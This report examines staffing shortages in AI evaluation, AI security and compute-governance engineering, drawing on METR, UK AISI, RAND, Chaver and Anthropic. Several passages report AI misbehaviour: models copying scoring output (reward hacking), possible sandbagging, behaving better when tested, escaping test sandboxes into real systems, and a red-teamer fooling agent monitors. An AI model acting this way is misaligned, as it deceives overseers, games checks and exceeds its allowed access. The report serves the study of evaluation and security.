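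The next step is to build the environment, an isolated computer with the files, tools and scoring program the task needs. A task can become impossible if a software package is missing, or trivial if a file containing the answer is left behind. The environments also have to run in large numbers. METR's *Engineering Lead*, an early, undated job description, describes a platform for running a hundred AI agents in parallel. By 2026, METR wanted an infrastructure engineer who could keep many thousands of environments running at once.

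METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it, so someone then has to time them. METR has used contractors, who need the right expertise and enough free time to finish the task.

The engineer then runs the model, which has to perform well enough to show what it can do. A model works through a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of what it has done. If the scaffold loses the model's notes after three hours, the model may fail a 16-hour task it could otherwise have finished, and the evaluator will understate its capabilities. METR has studied how much different scaffolds change its results.

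The engineer also has to check for cheating. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 runs, but in 4 of them it found the scoring program and copied the expected output. Its real success rate is then 30 percent instead of 50. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI system that reviewed the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR has since improved its automated monitors, but someone still has to decide whether a strange shortcut was cheating or a legitimate solution.

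METR expects the people who run its evaluations to write up the results for several audiences, including regulators and readers of system cards (the documents that labs publish about new models). The job requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail. Research judgment is only "nice to have," although the employers MATS interviewed prized it in researchers. An engineer whom a research team would turn down for weak judgment might do well in this job.

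The AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction in its June 2026 notice. Scientists need good research taste, while engineers need to write production-quality code and understand what researchers need. Both must be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

### How labor grows with the length of a task

Timing people on tasks takes more labor as the tasks get longer. If an evaluator has *n* tasks that each take *t* hours, and times *k* people on each, it needs

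*H* = *ntk*

hours of skilled work. As an illustration, assume 50 tasks of 16 hours, each timed with 3 people. That takes 2,400 hours, or 60 weeks of full-time work, before any engineering. In a different study, METR assumed that skilled human work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the timing would cost $360,000.

The calculation holds only if every attempt succeeds. If a third fail after taking just as long, the evaluator needs 3,600 hours to collect the same number of completion times.

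The table keeps the 50 tasks and 3 people and changes only the length of the tasks.

| Length of each task | Skilled hours | Full-time weeks | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,200 | 30 | $180,000 |
| 16 hours | 2,400 | 60 | $360,000 |
| 32 hours | 4,800 | 120 | $720,000 |
| 128 hours | 19,200 | 480 | $2,880,000 |

An evaluator could move from the second row to the last in a year. Newsroom America reports that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every four months, which would turn 16 hours into 128 after a year. METR found a slower pace over a longer period, with the length doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the tasks would need to be a little over 50 hours long after a year.

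METR has already run into this problem. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took contractors eight hours or less, and even its expanded set was nearly too easy for the best models by early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. The expanded set, released in January as Time Horizon 1.1, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 had measured human times and the other 26 relied on estimates.

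Timing three people on each of those 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours and cost about $94,000 at METR's assumed rate. The actual cost would be higher because many of the tasks take longer than eight hours, but METR could probably still afford it. It may be harder to find people who can do the work and spare several days for it, and then to have staff set up and check each attempt. METR may also have decided that estimates were good enough and that its engineers' time was better spent on new tasks.

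Estimating task times saves labor but makes the results easier to dispute. Witkin criticizes even the measured times, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its own peers. Timing ten people from varied backgrounds on each task, instead of three, would help address this criticism, but it would raise the 2,400 hours in the example to 8,000.

METR published an update in November 2026 with tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) lists eleven contributors. If all of them were METR staff, the project involved nearly a third of the roughly 35 people METR had that summer, though probably not full time.

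Evaluators can pay contractors to do much of the timing work, but the engineering is harder to outsource because whoever builds a task has to understand how a model might misread or exploit it. If each of the 50 tasks takes an engineer two weeks to design, build and fix, which is only a guess, that adds 4,000 hours, or about two people working full time for a year. An evaluator with plenty of money but few engineers could pay to time more people than it has good tasks for.

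### METR's money and its vacancies

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR had raised a lot of money but couldn't find enough researchers to hire. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which reports the interview, says METR had about 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, a figure METR's own advertisement confirms. METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

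Assuming each employee costs $600,000 a year, including benefits, office space and computing, $71 million would pay for METR's existing staff for more than three years. The donors may have spread their commitments over a longer period, but METR clearly has enough money to hire many more people.

METR's funding is fairly recent. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was still asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, so the claim that people are its main limit covers less than a year. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Limited funding may explain some of that slow growth.

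METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June gave donors a more cheerful account, crediting "strong interest from candidates," along with donors' support, for its recent hiring. METR recruited researchers from top doctoral programs and moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. Both accounts could be true, because an employer can have many applicants and still find too few who meet its bar. They also serve different purposes, since a progress report has to reassure donors that METR is spending their money well, while an interview about a shortage might bring in applicants.

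Barnes was talking about researchers, which could mean people who choose the questions or people who build and run the tests. But the merged opening METR advertised that spring was mostly for execution and software skills, which suggests it needed people to build and run the tests.

METR's infrastructure job is a good test of scarcity because it is more specific than the general opening for technical staff. METR (2026) first posted it on March 24 and still listed it in June. The job requires at least eight years of experience with cloud systems and pays $285,548 to $428,581. The general opening requires no set number of years and has the same minimum salary, but its maximum is 17 percent higher. METR seems willing to pay more for an outstanding person who can run research than for an outstanding cloud engineer. This is modest evidence that people who can run research are harder to find, though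 METR may just consider them more useful.

METR has to compete with labs for these people. One of its researchers received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while working on a report about the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR says its base salaries match those of top labs, but it can't offer shares. It does have an advantage in hiring foreign applicants because, as a nonprofit, it can sponsor H-1B visas without the annual lottery that limits most companies.

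Hiring also affects how much work METR can take on. In a statement reproduced in *The situation we are in*, Barnes describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. She says METR struggles to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. If METR turned down or delayed work because it lacked staff, that would indicate a real shortage.

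### Where METR found its staff

Hiring from other safety organizations would fill METR's vacancies without easing the field's shortage. METR's leadership once estimated that two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic replied by naming 14 people who had been involved in AI safety for years, and guessed that most would be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

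The disagreement was mostly about what to count. Some of the 14 had been grantmakers, summer fellows or part-time contractors. One came straight from an undergraduate degree, and another left a doctorate in theoretical computer science partway through. METR's answers about each person suggest that five or six had full-time technical safety experience, more than its first estimate but far fewer than 14.

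Most people on the list had never held a full-time technical safety job, so METR gave the field more technical workers. But many already cared about AI risk and might have found another way to work on it. METR may therefore have added evaluators without recruiting many people from outside the existing community.

The small number with direct experience also suggests that people can learn evaluation work on the job. If so, a shortage of experienced evaluators would ease over time, as long as METR has enough senior staff to teach new ones. But the list groups engineers with researchers and managers, so it's unclear whether engineers learn the work as quickly as the others.

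### Pay ceilings, passports and vetting

Government institutes have less freedom to respond to a shortage. The table compares METR's two openings with two from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The AISI openings are *Research Engineer, AISI*, taken from an April 2026 copy of the posting, and the one in the June notice for its Model Transparency team.

| Job | Yearly pay | Experience | Nationality and visas |
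|---|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | No set number of years | METR can probably sponsor a visa |
| METR, infrastructure engineer | $285,548–428,581 | At least 8 years | METR can probably sponsor a visa |
| UK AISI, research engineer | £85,000–135,000 | All levels | Listed groups only, no sponsorship |
| UK AISI, Model Transparency | £85,000–95,000 expected, up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates | Range of levels | May consider any nationality |

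At $1.30 to the pound, METR's minimum salary is about £220,000, more than twice what UK AISI expects to pay for the June post. Some of that gap exists because salaries are higher in California than in London. Apollo Research is a fairer comparison because, like UK AISI, it is in London and tests the labs' models. Its advertised maximum of £200,000 is £55,000 above the top of UK AISI's usual range.

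UK AISI also has little room to compete on pay as the market changes. Between the two notices, base salaries rose by 4 percent, but the technical allowance fell by the same amount, so total pay at each level did not change. METR, by contrast, raised its range for technical staff in the six months to June 2026. UK AISI may not have needed to raise its offers, or its rules may have prevented it. According to the April notice, new staff should also expect to start at the bottom of their pay band, which makes it harder for UK AISI to outbid another employer for a particular engineer.

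The comparison leaves out UK AISI's pension. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, or about £12,800 a year for someone at the lower level in the table. The April notice appears to apply the same percentage to the whole £85,000, which would nearly double the contribution, but this is probably a mistake.

UK AISI's nationality rules vary between job notices. The April job is open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens who already have the right to work, many Europeans with settled status, and a few other groups. That rules out most Americans, even those already working in London. Two months later, the institute said it might be able to hire people of any nationality for Model Transparency. A rejected applicant might therefore have had the right skills but been ineligible for that particular job.

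Successful candidates need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before they can start. UK AISI strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. The selection process can have six stages, from a CV review to an interview with senior leaders. A lab could hire an engineer before UK AISI finishes, even if the engineer preferred the government job.

The April notice suggests that UK AISI expects to find more good candidates than it has places for. It sets up a 12-month reserve list, so the institute can offer later openings to people who passed but didn't get a job. The institute may also offer a lower-level post to someone who narrowly misses the standard. Reserve lists are common in the British civil service, though, so this isn't strong evidence against a shortage.

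UK AISI's many postings for researchers and software engineers on the 80,000 Hours board don't establish which skills are scarcest either, because they don't show how many jobs it failed to fill. The two notices also give no turnover figures. If engineers leave after a year for better-paid work, UK AISI could fill every job on time and still lack experienced staff.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a wider pay gap. Ordinary federal salary scales stop below $200,000, well short of METR's minimum. Most permanent civil service jobs also require US citizenship, so many foreign researchers who could work for METR on a visa would be ineligible. The center may be able to borrow staff or use contractors, but they often can't stay as long as permanent employees.

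The EU AI Office hires under EU staff rules, which normally require citizenship of a member country. This may help explain why leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had trouble finding European citizens who know AI safety. The office also gets outside help, including technical assistance from METR. That is sensible when it can't hire every specialist it needs, but it adds to the workload of METR, which is also short of people.

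Because of these rules, a government vacancy may have little to do with how many capable engineers exist. If UK AISI could sponsor visas for every job, it might fill some posts with people who already have the skills. The rules don't show how many funded posts are empty.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

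This could quickly use up METR's staff. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees this kind of access, according to Mother Jones. That is about one in six, based on the summer figure of 35 staff. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Placing six people at each would take 24, leaving 11 for everything else, including administration. Other evaluators could share the work, and some people might cover more than one lab, but METR would still have to grow a lot.

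Embedded work also calls for different skills from building tasks. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehavior. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model would, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. This required a good understanding of someone else's production systems and some skill at attacking them. In a second project, which ended in November, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If they were there full time, that one report took 44 person-weeks.

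*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't do the job Amodei describes because it has too few staff, isn't independent of Anthropic, and can't act without the company's permission. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees.

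Stricter independence rules would make suitable evaluators harder to find. The engineers who best understand a lab's systems have usually worked there, and may still have friends there or own shares in the company. METR now requires staff to withdraw from a project if they receive a job offer from the lab they are assessing. The rule is reasonable, but a lab's recruiters could remove an evaluator from a project just by making an offer. Someone like Benton could be especially useful for examining Anthropic's training but unsuitable for judging whether Anthropic had behaved well. METR could have him assess a different lab, but it would lose much of the benefit of his experience.

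State laws will add to the demand. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California has a registry of auditors. An audit requirement also brings funding, because someone has to pay for the audit. METR doesn't take money from labs, so it would have to fund such audits with donations or leave them to auditors willing to charge the companies.

An audit might mostly involve reading records and interviewing staff to see whether a company followed its own safety plan. Lawyers and accountants with some technical training could do much of that. Auditors would need an evaluation engineer to rerun a test, inspect the software or find out whether a model cheated. Predictions of a large shortage of these engineers in 2028 are premature until it is clear how much testing the audits will include.

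METR says in its hiring notice for the evaluation team that it can't yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal place in regulation would require. More engineers would help, and so would better shared software. METR has made Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, freely available, and at least one government unit can use it instead of building its own.

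### Whether cyber evaluation already has enough people

Cyber evaluation, which tests whether models can break into computer systems, may be an exception to the shortage. The claim that this area is already well staffed comes from Chaver's investigation of AI security staffing, and there are good reasons to take it seriously. The security industry has long used hacking contests to train and select people, so evaluators have ready-made tasks and experienced people they can time on those tasks. Success is also easy to check, since the model either gets into the system or doesn't.

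Much of the work METR wants to expand is less straightforward. METR is studying monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehavior from a model's actions and reasoning. It also wants to measure propensities, or what models tend to do when nobody is directing them to misbehave. Models often recognize that they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR has considered building very realistic simulations to avoid this, but isn't sure they will work. An engineer wouldn't learn from hacking contests how to make a simulated office convincing enough for a model to treat it as real.

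Cyber evaluators already know how to build isolated environments, run agents in them and look for unintended ways to get a high score. They would mainly need to learn how to design tasks in a new subject and judge less clear-cut results. METR could test how far these skills transfer by hiring a few cyber evaluators and timing how long they take to build a good AI research task. If they manage it within a few months, other evaluation organizations could recruit from a much larger group of engineers than the current hiring difficulties suggest.

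## Headcounts and staffing decisions in AI security

A lab's security engineers keep attackers, and increasingly the lab's own models, out of systems they shouldn't reach, which is nearly the opposite of a cyber evaluator's job. Security appears on 48.7 percent of the labs' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, but that figure measures demand, not scarcity. The evidence about scarcity comes mainly from one attempt to count the people in the field, a review by 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic's decision to move many of its own engineers into security and related work.

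### What security engineers do

Much of the job is reducing the number of people and programs that can reach the model weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of staff and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program that obtains the weights can't send them anywhere without permission, and it made internal services check each other's identity before communicating.

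A large lab divides this work among specialists. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates hosted outside the company's main website, lists separate teams for identities and passwords, cloud systems and clusters, the software that engineers write, and the investigation of break-ins and insider threats. Other engineers secure the operating system and the low-level software that starts each machine.

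Security engineers also isolate the environments where a lab tests its models. This work became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It requires some knowledge of how models behave, which an engineer used to human users might not have. For example, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every test can be solved, because an AI agent that can't finish a task often looks for another way to do it.

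### Five levels of attacker

The most widely used description of what protecting a model's weights requires comes from the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed just over 30 experts on security, AI and insider threats, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers a system could probably stop, and suggested what kind of security team each level needs.

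| Level | Attackers it should stop | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, including one who has dealt directly with capable state hackers |
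| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100 people or more, including at least ten who have dealt directly with capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A dedicated team looking for unknown software flaws, and probably help from government |

A lab can't easily train people for the top two security levels. RAND wants the ten experienced people on an SL4 team to have worked on both attack and defense. Attacking other people's computers without permission is a crime almost everywhere, so people mostly learn to attack at this level in intelligence agencies, the armed forces or companies that work for them. Studying past attacks is a poor substitute. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

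Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so an engineer who has spent ten years protecting a bank from fraud may never have had to plan for them.

The largest cloud companies run many of the data centers. At SL4, the weights have to be kept on physically separate machines that communicate with the outside through specialized hardware. RAND's researchers suspect that no cloud company's standard service can provide this, so reaching SL4 would require changing how parts of the data center work. Engineers who have built and secured data centers for Amazon, Google or Microsoft are the most likely to know how to make those changes.

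The team sizes in the table are rough expert judgments. Each level includes all the requirements below it, so the 5 percent rule from SL3 still applies at SL4. A company with 4,000 staff would need 200 security people at either level, and the SL4 figure of 100 matters only for companies with fewer than 2,000 staff. The experts also disagreed about the higher levels, which affects whether a lab needs one veteran of state hacking or ten. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

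In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3 in May 2025. Labs don't publish their level, and they have had more than a year to improve since then. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 possible for American labs. She argues that labs can't just copy the government's staffing rules, because US security clearances take too long and many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens. People with intelligence experience are mostly citizens with clearances, so a lab that wants them on the same team as foreign technical staff who lack clearances has to find another way to vet people.

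### How Chaver arrived at 120 people

Chaver, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, set out to learn which security problems have too few people working on them. She left out research that relies heavily on machine learning, such as studying what happens inside models. She then listed the organizations working on each problem, estimated how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects, and compared the totals.

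In her investigation, she shortlisted five problems, which she groups as AI infrastructure security. About 120 people have contributed significantly to work on them with the most extreme risks in mind. Many work on them only part-time, so she estimates the total at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. The table below splits the first problem, securing models, into secrecy and sabotage.

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
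|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms secret | 30–40 |
| Preventing sabotage of a model during development | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use or train powerful models | 2–10 |
| Verifying what computing power is used for | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers that may not be trustworthy | 5–15 |
| Preventing and detecting rogue AI systems running out of human control | 1–5 |

The rows add up to between 88 and 150, with a midpoint of 119, which fits Chaver's total. The smallest rows are the most striking and the least certain. If she missed one team of five people working on rogue systems, the true number for that row could be double her highest estimate.

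Chaver calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says she probably missed independent and non-public research. Labs keep much of their security work private, so she could have missed a lot of it. She counted people who advance the field, not the larger group who manage passwords and respond to alarms. Her number can't include everyone who protects a lab's systems, because a single lab at RAND's fourth level would need about 100 security staff.

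A low headcount doesn't prove a shortage. Five people might be working on a problem because only five jobs exist. Chaver's account suggests this is often the case outside the labs, where she calls the organizations that could turn policy proposals into working technology "underdeveloped and often missing." An engineer who wanted to work on some of these problems would first have to find an employer or start an organization. Policy research organizations are further along, and she says several could take on more people.

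The backgrounds Chaver considers scarcest are:

- mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, the largest cloud companies or national security
- people who have worked in depth on the infrastructure, systems or hardware behind machine learning
- people who can write technical standards or persuade governments and companies to adopt them.

She also lists founders and leaders who could start new projects. She doesn't report vacancies, salaries or failed searches for any of these groups, so the list is an informed opinion about what the field needs. Coefficient Giving funds this work, and her post invites readers to apply for its money. She therefore sees a wide range of projects, but she also has an interest in attracting people to them.

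### Whether security is harder to learn than AI

A 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, reaches similar conclusions. It finds the field short of people in general, with the greatest demand in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It adds a rare fourth group, people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine-learning systems. Chaver helped with the review, so its agreement with her isn't independent confirmation.

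According to the review, security people can pick up the AI knowledge they need much faster than AI people can learn security. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves. Security requires a habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes time and practice. If this is right, the quickest way to fill these jobs is to recruit from the ordinary security industry rather than pay to train machine-learning researchers in security.

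The shortage described in the review is hard to reconcile with the claim that security people can learn AI easily. If they can, people who understand both fields shouldn't stay rare for long. Perhaps few security people have tried because the jobs are new, or perhaps the basic concepts are easy to learn but a real understanding of machine-learning systems isn't. 80,000 Hours says most roles require little or no AI knowledge at the start, so the claim and the shortage could both be true, but of different jobs.

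Practitioners give some support to the second explanation. Vijay (2025), in *What I Wish More People Knew About AI in Cybersecurity*, writes that many people in security know the buzzwords but still find AI unfamiliar in their work. Lucas, in *AI Security Interviews*, goes beyond conceptual study and tells candidates to build and deploy several kinds of machine-learning application, to give them context for the products they will assess. But Lucas says the applications don't need to be good, and an experienced programmer could probably build some rough ones in a few weeks. Neither writer shows that security people find AI especially hard.

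A limit on copying from RAND's report shows where deeper knowledge matters. RAND suggests that a lab could let researchers run any code on a server holding the weights if the server sends out less than 1 percent of the weights' size each year. If the weights take up *S* gigabytes, a thief needs only a fraction *f* of that data, and the server releases *r* gigabytes a year, copying takes

*fS* / *r*

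years. For a model of 1,000 gigabytes and a limit of 10 gigabytes a year, copying everything would take a century, which sounds safe. But models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the lab stores them at 16 bits, the thief needs only a quarter of the data. RAND also warns that for some model designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together these reduce *f* to one sixteenth and the time to just over six years. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are.

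A security engineer could learn about rounding in an afternoon, which supports 80,000 Hours' view. Knowing when to ask about it is harder, because someone has to track new ways to shrink models and notice when one makes last year's limit unsafe.

How much of this knowledge a job needs depends on what the engineer is protecting. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that securing frontier AI doesn't require novel practices, and that access controls, layered defenses and constant monitoring still matter. But he said that models, and the software that turns them into agents, fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security wasn't designed to handle. Fixed rules are better suited to the computers agents run on and the tools they can use. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support, though this distinction doesn't obviously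 serve their interests.

80,000 Hours is therefore probably right about engineers who restrict access or secure clusters, but its claim is weaker for those who have to predict what a model will do. No one seems to have run a fair test, which would give experienced security and machine-learning engineers three months of training in each other's field, then set both groups the same tasks.

### What Anthropic's reassignment shows

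Anthropic has come closest to trying something like this, though with product engineers and no comparison group. On August 31, 2026, it announced that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a push that began in early April, well before the summer's incidents. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

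Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's staff were running far more AI agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

Anthropic may have reassigned staff because it couldn't find enough security engineers outside the company. It left an advertisement for a senior security engineer up for six months, which is consistent with that explanation. But Anthropic doesn't mention outside hiring in its account of the push, and it had other good reasons to use its own people.

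Speed was one reason not to hire for this work. If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks each on it, they supplied 1,500 weeks of labor, about as much as 29 people would in a year. Anthropic's candidate guide describes a coding interview, a system design interview, a discussion of a past project, two days of further interviews and reference checks. Even with plenty of excellent applicants, the company could hardly have put 150 of them through that process and taught them its systems by early summer. It also didn't need 150 permanent employees for a temporary job.

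Many of the tasks suited existing staff anyway. Retiring an old service safely requires knowing which programs depend on it, and the engineers who wrote those programs know that better than a new security specialist would. Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that many of its goals need large company-wide efforts, so it may consider moving staff between departments normal.

The reassignment is better evidence about how quickly engineers can become useful in security. Product engineers did enough in two or three months for most teams to meet their criteria, which suggests that much security work doesn't take years to learn. However, Anthropic's security team directed the push and presumably decided what to fix. If one specialist can guide ten ordinary engineers, a lab can expand its security work quickly without hiring many specialists, but for each specialist it lacks, it also loses the work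 those ten engineers could have done.

Anthropic admits that during the push it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its July incidents occurred. Adding engineers didn't help with a weakness that nobody had identified as a priority. This is only one case, and hindsight makes the gap look obvious, but it suggests that the scarcest skill may be recognizing which new systems need protection.

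Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150 worked on security and how many on reliability or privacy. The total is still larger than Chaver's count for all five of her problems. A shortage of specialists would hurt a nonprofit with 35 employees more than a rich lab, because only the lab can temporarily move many people to security by postponing new products.

### Two different shortages

People who say that AI safety lacks security staff often point to a shortage across the security industry. An older policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cited an estimate that the cybersecurity workforce needed to grow by 62 percent to meet businesses' demands. The brief treated people who know both security and AI as a separate need, a distinction that still matters.

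Frontier labs can largely avoid the general shortage by paying more. Anthropic offers at least $405,000 for a senior security engineer, so it can probably recruit from banks, hospitals and most software companies, which are then left with the vacancies. Higher pay does much less to increase the number of people who have secured machine-learning clusters against foreign intelligence services, because few have had the chance to. Labs that bid for them mostly hire them from each other.

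Figures for the general cybersecurity market do not describe this smaller group specifically. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that 28.5 percent of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills in the six months to March 2026, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier. In the United States, median pay in these postings was 14.9 percent above the median for all cybersecurity postings.

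But the AI skills these employers want are mainly Python, writing prompts, coordinating AI agents, running machine-learning software and securing AI. Someone could have most of these skills without knowing how to protect a model's weights. The pay gap may also reflect seniority or location. Demand for AI skills from ordinary security employers might eventually give the labs more candidates, but for now it adds competition for the same people.

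The same research, from a consortium that Cisco founded, included a survey of 8,000 security leaders. When asked what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49 percent chose practical experience with AI agents and 48 percent chose technical depth in security. These results are too close to support the idea that security skill is much scarcer than experience with agents. They don't refute 80,000 Hours either, since experience with agents may be rare because agents are new, and probably few of the jobs in the survey were at AI labs.

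### AI tools that find software flaws

Labs might need fewer security engineers if models could do part of the work. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos than in the whole previous year, according to 80,000 Hours. Meserole says AI can also help write and test fixes, sort through alarms and catch mistakes while engineers are still writing code. RAND's SL4 team includes top experts who can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and a lab with a model like Mythos may need fewer of them.

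Attackers can use the same kind of tool. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI is speeding up both the discovery of flaws and their use in attacks. Defenders therefore have less time to respond to each flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) adds that finding flaws faster doesn't by itself make an organization safer.

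At first, better tools can create more work for people. Suppose a team finds and fixes 20 flaws a month. A new tool lets it find 200 a month but fix only 40, so the backlog grows by 160 a month. If the software contains 1,000 flaws and engineers add no more, the team finds them all in five months and needs another 20 months to fix the remaining 800. After that, it would have little left to do. But engineers keep writing new code, much of it now with AI, so the work may never run out.

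So far, the tools haven't visibly reduced demand. Cybersecurity job demand in the G7 countries grew by 9.5 percent in the six months to March 2026, faster than in the previous six months. That period ended just before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest models' effect. Anthropic moved its 150 engineers that spring, when it was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes.

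Tools that find flaws in code also address only some of RAND's 38 methods of theft. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, stealing a password or tampering with equipment before it arrives. As labs give AI agents more access to their systems, the agents become potential insider threats. Someone has to decide what each agent may access and notice when it exceeds those limits, and Chaver estimates that at most 15 people have worked on designing such permissions.

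## Hardware and chip-security engineers in compute governance

In compute governance, security engineers may have to treat a chip's owner as the adversary, whereas a lab's security engineers defend machines for their owner. A regulator or treaty partner wants to know where a chip is, what it ran or how much training it did, but the evidence comes from a machine that someone else controls and can take apart. Making that evidence trustworthy takes engineering skills that most AI safety teams never use. Few employers in the field have jobs for people with those skills, so a shortage is hard to measure.

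### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip whose owner might lie. Satellite signals often can't get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that researchers have faked GPS signals for about $200 and recommends timing a signal instead.

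A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t* km.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits at routers. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the limit for each one.

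IAPS tried the method on real delays between cities. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, so a chip with that delay is within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly not in China. Between Shanghai and Osaka, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so a chip with that delay could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. The delay doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it doesn't rule that out, so a regulator would investigate.

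An owner can slow the replies down, but this only raises the limit and makes the chip look more suspicious. Other faults are more serious:

| Fault | Effect on a 10-millisecond reading | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the chip's key to another machine | The 1,000 km limit applies to the other machine, and the chip could be anywhere | Chip designers and side-channel testers |
| The landmark's random numbers are predictable | The owner can send the reply early, so the limit is too low | Cryptographers |
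| The software subtracts too much time for signing | The limit is 100 km too low for each extra millisecond | Firmware engineers |
| An attacker controls the landmark | The reading is worthless | Server security engineers |
| The signal travels by radio or laser instead of fiber | The true limit is up to 1,500 km | Network engineers |

Regulators could allow for the last fault by always assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. But the limit for the Tokyo chip would then rise to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS's experiments suggest that under this stricter rule, perhaps more than half of checks would fail to clear correctly located chips.

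Private fiber lines can't carry signals faster than the limit of 200 km per millisecond, but they can mislead a regulator who relies on typical internet delays. Suppose the regulator clears any chip whose signal reaches Osaka in under 10 milliseconds one way, because signals from Shanghai normally take 24. A signal on a direct private line from Shanghai could take about 7, so the regulator would wrongly clear a chip there.

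### Proving which chip replied

Signed attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and, in some designs, of the software it is running. Cryptographers design the exchange, and firmware engineers write the low-level software that carries it out and prevent the chip's owner from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw. Nvidia's H100 appears to have this protection, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is probably not secure enough, so fixing it might require new chips.

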